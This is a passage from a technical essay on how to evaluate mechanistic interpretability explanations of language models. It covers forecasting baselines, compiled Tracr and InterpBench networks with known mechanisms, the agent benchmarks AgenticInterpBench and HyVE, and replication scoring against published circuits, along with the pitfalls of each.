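| Copying A from the Oakland prompt gives "Sacramento" | yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Copying A from a Houston prompt leaves "Austin" | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Switching off B gives an answer that isn't a capital | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Switching off B gives another state's capital | no | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

One standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared error:

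Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability that the reader gave to claim k, and yₖ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it's false. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Here the reader with the account scores about 0.02, the reader with shuffled labels 0.41, and the reader with only the task 0.19.

The value of the account is the difference between the reader's error without it, 0.19, and with it, 0.02. Comparing the account with the shuffled version would exaggerate its value, because the wrong labels misled that reader. The shuffled version tests whether the labels have anything to do with the result. If an account helps simply by listing which groups matter or by reminding the reader how such circuits usually work, the shuffled version would help nearly as much.

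Language models are inexpensive to use as readers, but their training data may include descriptions of the Dallas circuit. A model trained on the published account could predict well from the task alone, without the explanation, and could also detect swapped labels. Using new or obscure prompts reduces this risk.

### Why the baselines matter

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a forecasting test, run at Anthropic, in which a baseline of this kind changed the conclusion. The paper's system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For instance, when asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

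For each experiment, readers were asked whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Some readers saw only the transcript. Others could also use one of three tools that describe the model's activations: an activation oracle, which answers questions about them; a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of each one; or a list of active features with their labels.

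The table gives the reader's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that the reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Available to the reader | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
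| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and labelled features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Compared with the top row, the tools added nothing, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. Without that comparison, a score of 0.81 would look like good evidence for the tools. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the prompts and settings.

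The tools did affect the readers' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't. More than four-fifths of these changes were towards "no effect", so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't.

In one example, a plausible description misled the reader. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, but the user hadn't named a channel. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations were about famous streamers, and "xqc" is one. The reader concluded that the default didn't matter, and lowered its predicted probability that changing the default would have an effect from 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

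These results don't transfer directly to circuit explanations. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of behaviour, and the tools describe what is in the activations but not what causes what. In a check of the claims where the edit mattered, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6%. A circuit explanation does state such links, so it might help where these tools didn't. Karvonen and colleagues mention the lack of circuit-level access as one possible reason for their result. They also barred the readers from intervening, because editing the prompt would have revealed the answer and editing the activations would have nearly done so. A test of circuit explanations would need the same rule.

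Their other experiments give more reasons to include a reader who sees only the task. They described four behaviours whose causes researchers had found with the autoencoder, left out the causes, and asked two older Claude models to guess them. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. One of the four was that a model plans its rhymes ahead when it writes poetry, which the Claude models may have known from earlier publications. Whether they guessed the published cause or remembered it, reading it would have told them little that was new.

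Whether an explanation seems to help can depend on how strong the reader is. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models as readers. The explanations helped the weakest readers and misled the strongest, because they contained specific claims that were often wrong. These errors did less harm to weak readers, whose own forecasts were poor. A study with a single weak reader could therefore have reported that the explanations helped.

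In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues add that most interpretability case studies in Anthropic's reports on its models do not compare the results with what someone could learn from the transcript alone. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, though they think the tools can be valuable for questions that no other method can answer.

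### Forecasts that need no explanation

A written explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict the effects of interventions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the results of activation patching directly. A typical prompt was "Paris is the capital of", with a list of possible answers. They replaced an activation with one from the same prompt with Rome in place of Paris. The trained model was given the original prompt, the new activation, and the layers and token where it was inserted, and had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

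The table shows how often forecasters got both parts right for Qwen3-8B.

| Forecaster | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without seeing the new activation | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% |

Training greatly improved the forecaster's predictions, but most of the improvement didn't depend on seeing the activation that the experimenters had inserted. The forecaster did almost as well with only the prompt and the location of the edit.

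Li and colleagues had anticipated this problem. In the raw data, most edits left the answer unchanged, and edits at a few locations always changed it, so they rebalanced the examples. Their published counts for a second network, Llama-3.1-8B, suggest that shortcuts remained. A rule based only on the block of layers and the kind of token edited (for example, the final token of the city's name, or the listed answer that fits the donor prompt) could always predict the outcome that was more common there in training. This rule would correctly predict whether the answer changes in 82% of test examples, and would also score about 82% on Li and colleagues' reported measure, which gives equal weight to both outcomes. Their trained forecaster scored 77.5%, or 73.9% without the activation.

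The comparison favors the rule, which is given the listed answer that fits the donor prompt, while the trained forecaster has to infer it from the activation. If the rule treats that answer like the other wrong ones, its score on the same measure falls to about 74%. The rule also can't name the new answer, which is the harder question. On the simpler question, though, even the weaker version of the rule comes close to the trained forecaster.

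It is also uncertain whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. Li and colleagues found that Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to predict the effects of prompt edits and found no such advantage. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only with more training data when the behaviours are so varied.

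The main consequence for scoring explanations is that accurate forecasts don't show that anyone has understood the mechanism. The forecaster that Li and colleagues trained answers without stating which components represent what, so it contains no explanation that could be right or wrong. If a reader with an explanation gets 64% of such questions right, the same reader might have got 60% just by knowing the usual effects of edits at each location. It would therefore be sensible to give a table of those usual effects to the reader who otherwise gets only the task.

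An explanation should have an advantage on interventions that differ from all the earlier ones. A forecaster trained on single edits may have little relevant data when an experimenter swaps the state and the request at once. A reader with a correct explanation of how the two combine can work out the answer, "Los Angeles", without having seen such an experiment.

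## Agreement with a mechanism known in advance

A reader can forecast a network's behaviour well and still be wrong about how it works, and a false account can pass intervention tests. Such errors would be easier to catch if someone already knew the mechanism. Published circuits are an unreliable reference for this. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked GPT-2's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John and found that some components outside the circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Researchers can instead choose a mechanism first and then build a network that carries it out.

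### From a program to a network

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts from sequences that have one value per token. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together move information between tokens, as an attention head does. "Select" makes a table showing which positions each position attends to, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions.

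This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

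Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler of that name, which turns a RASP program into a working transformer without any training. It takes six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. List the values that each node could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Translate each node into an MLP or an attention head, using hand-made templates.
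4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each part comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. Write out the weights.

The compiled version of the running-fraction program has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the result. The MLP in the first layer writes is_x, and an attention head in the second layer averages it. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, so the head divides its attention almost equally among the selected positions and gives almost none to the rest.

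Anyone can now check labels for this network against its known mechanism. For example, the label "detects whether each token is x" is right for the MLP, but "finds the most recent x" is wrong for the head.

Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero. Each variable keeps its own dimensions in every layer, even where nothing uses them, so is_x can be read directly from the residual stream. A method for explaining networks might succeed on compiled networks only because their structure is so simple. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating these tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

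They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The running-fraction network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network had nearly perfect accuracy, but its method differed slightly from that of the original compiled network, so the known mechanism no longer described it exactly. The original stored each token's target position using a separate dimension for every possible position, while the compressed network apparently stored it as a single number.

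Training a transformer on the task from scratch is even less safe. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had written programs. Seven reached at least 99.5% accuracy, but the attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task. For sorting, a network with one layer fewer than the program needs was just as accurate, apparently by counting how often each symbol occurs.

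### Training a network to keep the mechanism

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers trained both to follow a chosen mechanism and to get the answers right. Of these, 85 follow programs compiled by Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit.

The method extends one from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). Interchange interventions usually test whether a finished network behaves as a causal model predicts. This method instead uses the mismatch between the two as a training loss and adjusts the network's weights to remove it. The compiled network serves as the causal model. The new network has more attention heads than the program needs. Gupta and colleagues align each MLP in the program with the new network's MLP in the same layer, and each head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

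Each training step uses two inputs. With x, a, c, x as the base and a, x, x, x as the donor, the three losses would work like this:

1. **Interchange loss.** Pick a component that the program uses, such as the MLP that computes is_x, and copy its activation from the donor run into the base run in both networks. The compiled network now averages 0, 1, 1, 1 and outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The loss measures how far the new network's output is from this.
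2. **Strictness loss.** Pick a spare component in the new network and copy its activation from the donor run. The output should still be the correct answer for the base, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
3. **Behaviour loss.** Run the new network without any intervention and compare its output with the correct answer.

Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss, and they call the whole procedure strict interchange intervention training. Without this loss, spare components outside the circuit can take part in the computation. Suppose one component should compute 3x + 2, and the network has two spares. One spare could add x to the output while the other subtracts it. The answers would be right, and every interchange on the main component would work as predicted, but both spares would still affect the output.

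For the first 16 compiled programs, Gupta and colleagues intervened on one spare component at a time. For 69 later ones, they intervened on each spare with a probability of 50%, often changing several at once, because spares could otherwise learn to compensate for each other. The first 16 networks all reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on validation data, where swapping a spare component never changed their output. The later networks came within a fraction of a percentage point of these results.

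Strict training produces weights that look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than compiled weights do. Gupta and colleagues compared weight distributions for the running-fraction task using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one.

Researchers can also count a method's mistakes when the mechanism is known. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a network trained this way so researchers can measure how much of a proposed circuit is correct and how much of the true circuit it includes. But training doesn't always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one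 program took too long to compile, which left eight. Collections like these therefore favour programs that are easy to train into a network.

### How well the networks follow their blueprints

In the running-fraction network, swapping a spare component's activation changed the output on at most 9% of test inputs, and for most spares it never did. Setting a spare component to zero is a harsher test, and it changed the output on up to 43% of inputs. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing tokens, zeroing one of the spares changed every output.

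Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the spare components at once with their averages. None of the running-fraction network's outputs then stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. About 84% were within 0.25, but 0.25 is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Networks that choose among categories did better, with accuracies between 63% and 100%.

They suggest that replacing so many components at once pushes the network into unnatural states. Another possible cause is that training intervened on only one spare at a time, which didn't prevent the spares from affecting the output jointly. Results from Geng and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks, all from the later batch, and replaced the signals from outside each circuit with values from other prompts. The circuits gave the same answers as the whole networks at least 97.3% of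 the time. The type of replacement also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

Strict training also controls only the output of each attention head, so the head may produce that output with a different attention pattern from the one in the program. This matters when someone uses the program to grade a description of the head.

### An answer key for labels

Khan and colleagues used 84 of the InterpBench networks to build AgenticInterpBench, a test of written explanations. They left out the Mary and John task because a language model might recall the published account of it, a problem that Haklay and colleagues also studied. The agent receives five examples of inputs and outputs, along with the circuit, so it doesn't have to find the components. It must explain what each component does and what task the network performs.

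The circuits contain 163 components. To label them, Khan and colleagues traced each trained component back to the program variable that it carries. Each component has a short description and one of five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Where it occurs | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Changes each token's value separately, for example by doubling it | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals into one | MLP | 33 |
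| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property and gives a yes or no | MLP | 15 |
| Router | Copies a value from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

In the running-fraction network, the MLP is an indicator and the head is an aggregator.

Someone could tag 104 of the 163 components (64%) correctly without looking inside any network, by calling every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator. A tag accuracy of 70% is therefore only a little better than this trivial rule.

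Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each description with the answer key and score it 0 if it is wrong, 1 if partly right and 2 if right. Khan and colleagues keep the lower score and rescale it to a range of 0 to 1. The judges mark the description of the task as right or wrong, and again the lower mark counts. The rule is deliberately strict because crediting a false claim about a mechanism does more harm than undervaluing an incomplete one. It also limits favouritism, which matters because both judges marked some of their own work. Each judge gave its own model a slightly higher task score than the other judge did, but this didn't change the ranking.

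To check the judges, two computer science graduate students marked 68 component descriptions and 40 task descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Agreement is given as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. For the three-point scale, Khan and colleagues used a version that treats a disagreement of two points as worse than a disagreement of one.

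| | Between the two people | Lower human mark and lower judge mark |
|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Task descriptions | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Plans for testing a hypothesis | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The judges are good enough to compare descriptions with the key. Agreement about plans was much weaker, so the earlier ranking of the models' plans, which put GPT-5.4 first, is less reliable. Khan and colleagues left plan quality out of the benchmark's official scores for this reason.

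High agreement doesn't guarantee that the key is right, because the people and the judges all used the same one. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the head in the running-fraction network attends more to "x" tokens. This description received only partial credit because, according to the key, the head attends equally to all earlier positions. That is true of the compiled head, but strict training doesn't force the trained head to work the same way. A strong preference for "x" would distort the fraction, but a mild one might not do so noticeably. Someone would have to inspect the trained head to find out whether the description or the key is wrong.

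### The agent's loop

HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues built, works on one component at a time:

1. **Observe.** The agent writes and runs code that records the component's activations or attention patterns, without changing anything.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes a role for the component in plain English. It hasn't seen the five tags yet, so they can't influence its reasoning.
3. **Validate.** It plans an intervention, runs it and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to treat unclear results as refutations.
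4. **Repeat if necessary.** After a refutation, it goes back to step 2 with a note of what it has ruled out. It can try three hypotheses, and if none succeeds, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

When it has finished all the components, the agent chooses their tags, writes their final descriptions and describes the whole task.

With Claude, the agent found that the running-fraction network's MLP output for "x" differed from its output for other letters by about 2.65, while the outputs for other letters differed from each other by at most 0.07. It proposed that the MLP detects "x". Replacing the output for "x" with the output for "c" then produced 97% of the change expected from changing the token itself, and the reverse swap produced 99%.

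The table gives the results for all 84 circuits with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task accuracy | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code runs without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Qwen's tags scored barely above the trivial rule's 64%, and even Claude's best score was only 15 points above the rule's. Writing descriptions is a harder test than tagging. Gemini's quality score of 0.59 means that at most 59% of its descriptions were fully right, because a partly right description earns half a point.

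### Right about the task, wrong about the parts

Gemini described the task correctly for 83% of the circuits, but its component descriptions were much less accurate. GPT-5.4 and Claude showed the same gap. This would be surprising if the task descriptions depended on the component descriptions.

But the agent can often work out the task from the examples. In one example for the running-fraction network, c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, from which a careful reader could guess the rule. The instructions for the final step even tell the agent to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanisms it has found, and to check its description against at least two of them. This is a sensible way to get the task right, but the agent can then score well on the task even when it is wrong about the components, since it may correct the summary without correcting the labels.

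Many of the tasks are also simple. The benchmark has only 43 attention heads, so at least 41 of the 84 circuits contain none. In those circuits, no information moves between tokens, and the network applies a rule such as doubling each number or checking whether it is prime. Five examples can reveal a rule like that without showing how the network carries it out.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Each circuit counts once towards task accuracy, but a circuit with ten components counts ten times towards description quality. If the agent does worse on larger circuits, this weighting lowers the description score.

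Khan and colleagues ran no comparison in which a model gets only the examples, so it's unclear how much of the 83% depends on examining the network. They did test how the agent performs when it skips one of its stages. The table shows task accuracy, with description quality in brackets.

| | All stages | Without observation | Without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 (0.46) | 0.59 (0.47) | 0.60 (0.45) |
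| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 (0.58) | 0.57 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.51) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 (0.59) | 0.73 (0.52) | 0.69 (0.53) |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.23 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.24) |

Both stages clearly helped Claude and Gemini. The differences for GPT-5.4 and Qwen are small, and GPT-5.4's may be noise, since its task accuracy varied by about 0.04 between repeated runs on a smaller set of circuits. Even Claude and Gemini kept most of their description scores without any causal test. These scores measure whether a description matches the key, so an untested guess gets the same credit as a well-supported conclusion. That difference matters a great deal on an ordinary network, where there is no key to check a guess against.

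In a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from their observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. Qwen averaged 1.41, mostly because it added details without evidence. The tests that followed were weaker and often incomplete. One plan for the running-fraction head was to replace its output with an average and check whether the damage depended on the fraction of "x" tokens. This would show that the network needs the head to compute the fraction, but not whether the head attends equally to all positions or favours "x", which Claude's description may have got wrong.

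Many tests also crashed because the models mixed up array dimensions, used helper functions incorrectly, or did not account for a start-of-text marker that shifts every position by one. GPT-5.4's code failed most often, so it left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did.

Giving the agent more freedom didn't fix this. Claude Code, which often skipped the interventions, and HyVE, using the same Claude model, both got 76.7% of their 31 shared tasks right. HyVE did better on tags and descriptions, a difference that the task score alone would not show.

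### A circuit in an ordinary network

Khan and colleagues tested whether the agent could explain a network that wasn't built for the test by giving it ten components of Llama-3-8B, which answers prompts of the form "A+B+C=". They started from *All for One* (2025), which found that models do this kind of mental arithmetic mainly at the last token, after a few middle layers bring in information from the other tokens.

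No program exists for this circuit, so Khan and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves, using interventions on 99 sums that Llama answers correctly. The table lists each component's role and Llama's accuracy after that component is removed. L16H21, for example, is head 21 in layer 16.

| Component | Role in the key | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | Brings A to the last token | 19% |
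| L15H13 | Brings B | 37% |
| L15H3 | Brings C | 75% |
| L15H31 | Backup for C | 98% |
| L16H1 | Second backup for C | 100% |
| MLP in layer 20 | Computes something useful for the sum, but not the answer itself | 74% |
| MLP in layer 29 | Contains the answer, but isn't needed | 100% |
| MLP in layer 31 | Contains the answer, but isn't needed | 99% |
| L26H3 and L28H18 | Contain the answer, but aren't needed | 100% each |

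The backups have a visible effect only when other heads are missing. With L15H3 removed, accuracy is 75%. Removing L15H31 as well lowers it to 41%, and also removing L16H1 lowers it to 12%. The last four components in the table are traps, because a lens can show signs of the answer in them even though removing any one of them does little or no harm.

Three people marked the descriptions, and the majority decided:

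| | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's work on L16H1 is the best example of the loop working. The agent first proposed that this head was the main source of C. Removing the head did no damage, so the agent rejected the idea and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed the head together with the other two sources of C, and accuracy fell as predicted.

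Gemini had the highest description score on the built networks but by far the lowest here. It often fell for the traps, treating a component as a cause of the answer because the answer could be read from it. One circuit with ten components is too little evidence to rank the models in general, but it shows that a model can score well on built networks and still do poorly on an ordinary one.

### How far the scores carry over

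On the scale used for the built networks, Claude scores 0.90 on the Llama circuit and 0.58 on AgenticInterpBench, while GPT-5.4 scores 0.75 and 0.46. The raters and the answer key were different, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, they complicate Gupta and colleagues' argument that a method that fails on their small networks won't give faithful results on large ones. The argument seems right for methods that search for circuits by a fixed procedure. But a language model that writes explanations may do better on an ordinary network if the network's components resemble ones the model has read about, and attention heads that fetch a number are probably more familiar than an MLP that carries out one line of an unusual program.

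The built networks also lack much of what makes ordinary ones hard to explain. Each performs a single task with a definite answer, whereas a language model does many things with the same components. Parts of an ordinary circuit often make some words a little more likely and others a little less, which RASP can't express. Gupta and colleagues didn't use the built networks to test methods for finding features, because networks this small contain too few features.

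An answer key taken from a program also describes a network at only one level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses strict training to produce networks that share a program but have 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads, and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. An accurate account of how one of these networks stores a variable could be wrong for another, although both have the same key. The key can't confirm such details, so a judge has to ignore them or mark them against the program, as with Claude's description of the running-fraction head.

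The most serious gap for circuit explanations is that the scores don't cover the connections between components. The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have 1.94 components on average, so a typical one has at most one connection. HyVE writes a short account of how information flows through each circuit, but nobody scores it. An agent could therefore get a perfect score while being wrong about which component feeds which. Scoring the connections should be fairly easy, because the programs specify them exactly. For the running-fraction network, Khan and colleagues had already recorded that the head uses the output of the first layer's MLP.

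## Agreement with published expert explanations

An ordinary language model doesn't come with a program to check explanations against. For a few circuits, though, researchers have worked out by hand what each part does and published their findings. In replication scoring, an explanation counts as right if it matches those findings. Haklay and colleagues scored an AI agent this way on six published circuits, then examined how far the scores could be trusted.

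### Six circuits and an agent

| Task | Network | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the sentence about Mary and John | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Pick a year later than the one in the prompt | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give the colour of an object mentioned earlier | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
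| Say what is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, receives the list of components and 20 prompts, and studies one component at a time. It can inspect attention patterns, decode the component's output into words with a lens, and patch in activations from prompts it writes itself. After each round it writes several hypotheses and chooses experiments to decide between them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the components by their finished descriptions and describes what each group does.

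As a baseline, Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of results from 10 prompts and had it describe each component in one pass, without letting it run further experiments.

A judge model, GPT-5, reads each description and picks the published role that fits it best. Khan and colleagues found that judge models are fairly reliable at comparing descriptions with an answer key. We calculate three measures of agreement from the judge's choices and the groups. The example below uses real published roles and invented agent answers. Name movers copy the right name to the output, negative name movers make the name they attend to less likely to be the output, and S-inhibition heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name.

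| Head | Published role | Judge's match for the agent's description | Agent's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H6 | name mover | name mover | 1 |
| L9H9 | name mover | name mover | 1 |
| L10H0 | name mover | name mover | 1 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | name mover | 1 |
| L7H3 | S-inhibition | S-inhibition | 2 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | name mover | 2 |

Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose own description matches the published role. Here it is 4/6, or 0.67.

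Cluster functionality accuracy uses the descriptions of the groups:

accuracy = (1/m) × Σⱼ (share of group j whose published role is the one the judge chose for group j)

where m is the number of groups. If the judge matches group 1 to "name mover" and group 2 to "S-inhibition", the result is (3/4 + 2/2) / 2, or 0.88.

Component assignment accuracy doesn't depend on the groups' written descriptions. It pairs each of the agent's groups with at most one published group, in whichever way makes the most components agree. Here 5 of the 6 components agree, so the accuracy is 0.83. Swapping the descriptions of the two groups would reduce cluster functionality accuracy to 0 but leave component assignment accuracy at 0.83.

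The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, though rarely perfectly. The one-pass baseline did about as well, so thousands of extra experiments did not consistently improve results on these measures.

Some of the agreement is also easy to reach. In the task about years, one published role covers all four MLP layers and the other covers all eight heads, so anyone who can tell an MLP layer from a head gets a perfect component assignment. In the task about boxes, 40 of the 64 entries in the key have the role "value fetcher", so giving every head that label would score 62.5% on component functionality.

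### Expert labels can be wrong or partial

When the agent's explanation disagrees with the published one, the published one is sometimes wrong. Head L2H6 in Pythia-160M has the published label "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

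Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) labelled this circuit in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which tracks how such circuits develop during training. They classified heads with numerical thresholds, which they acknowledge "can be arbitrary". Their score for previous-token behaviour is a head's average attention to the preceding token, so a head can score high even if it attends more to another token on most texts. The label has some basis, since 42% is a lot for one position among many, and it may hold better on the sentences about Mary and John. But an agent could lose marks for describing the head more exactly.

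According to the key, the 40 value fetchers attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all of them on 500 prompts. Only 12 attended most to the right object in at least half of the prompts, and the rate ranged from 2% for L14H13 to 90% for L15H5. For five heads, the lens most often decoded an object from the wrong box. The label is therefore often a poor description of each head, although the heads may find the right object jointly, and even 30% may be better than chance because each prompt mentions several objects.

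Researchers also revise labels as they learn more. In the key, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small is labelled a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the right name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on ordinary text and found that its behaviour is more general. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. A version of the head restricted to this behaviour kept 76.9% of its effect on the network's predictions. Another head in the key, L3H0, is labelled a "duplicate token head", but *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reclassifies it as a "prefix-attention" head and ranks it only 50th for duplicate-token behaviour.

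The keys divide roles differently. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression hurts the task in GPT-2 but can help in Pythia, where it suppresses the wrong name. The Pythia key therefore has separate roles for negative name movers, harmful copy suppression and helpful copy suppression, with one head in each. An agent could reasonably put the three heads in one group, but it would get credit for only one of them on component assignment.

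Even a perfectly consistent labeller may not reach full agreement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles to heads by a fixed rule based on attention statistics, and the labels agreed across repeated draws for only 77–87% of heads.

One way round a fallible key is to test the expert's answer along with the agent's. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, do this for single features. The agent searches 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a concept such as Portuguese, and the benchmark then runs the same measurements on the agent's feature and on an expert's. One of the scores is

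rank score = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r(agent) + r(expert))

where r is a feature's average position when all the features are ordered by how active they are on texts about the concept. If the expert's feature comes 10th and the agent's 5th, the agent scores 133, so it can beat the expert. On average the experts were still ahead, especially at steering the model's output towards the concept, where they scored 57.8 and the best agent 31.5. The same could work for circuits if a tester put the published description and the agent's through one intervention or forecasting test.

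### The score ignores the investigation

Haklay and colleagues recorded work by the agent on L9H9 that replication scoring leaves out. The agent noticed that the head attends to the person who isn't giving anything, and proposed five explanations. It then wrote new sentences with other verbs, with the names in the opposite order, with three people, and with a company and a client instead of two people. It concluded that the head finds human recipients but fails for companies.

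The judge only has to recognise a name mover in this explanation to give it full credit. It gives no credit for the tests or for the claim about companies, whether or not that claim is true. The agent also lost no credit for writing that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had addressed. An untested guess earns the same credit as a tested conclusion, as in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, so the baseline's similar scores are weak evidence that the agent's extra work was useless.

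### Recall and informed guessing

The paper may also have been in the language model's training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the circuit for the Mary and John sentences without web access or experiments. Its printed answer lists 16 of the 18 GPT-2 Small heads by layer and number under their published roles, with a couple of wrong additions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, but with more mistakes.

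This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while working as the agent, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's vocabulary. One explanation from the one-pass baseline, however, described L9H9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published roles perfectly, although Claude could recite most of them when asked.

A model can also agree with a published explanation without having memorised it. Claude said it had no specific information about the circuit for boxes, then said such a circuit would have to tie each object to its box, find the box in the question and copy out the object. This broadly matches the published explanation. Few circuits have published explanations, and these involve a small set of familiar roles, so a model that knows the literature has a good chance of guessing correctly.

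### Adding noise to the evidence

If Claude were answering from memory, spoiling its experimental results should make little difference. Haklay and colleagues tested this on the Mary and John circuit by mixing every result with a shuffled copy of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

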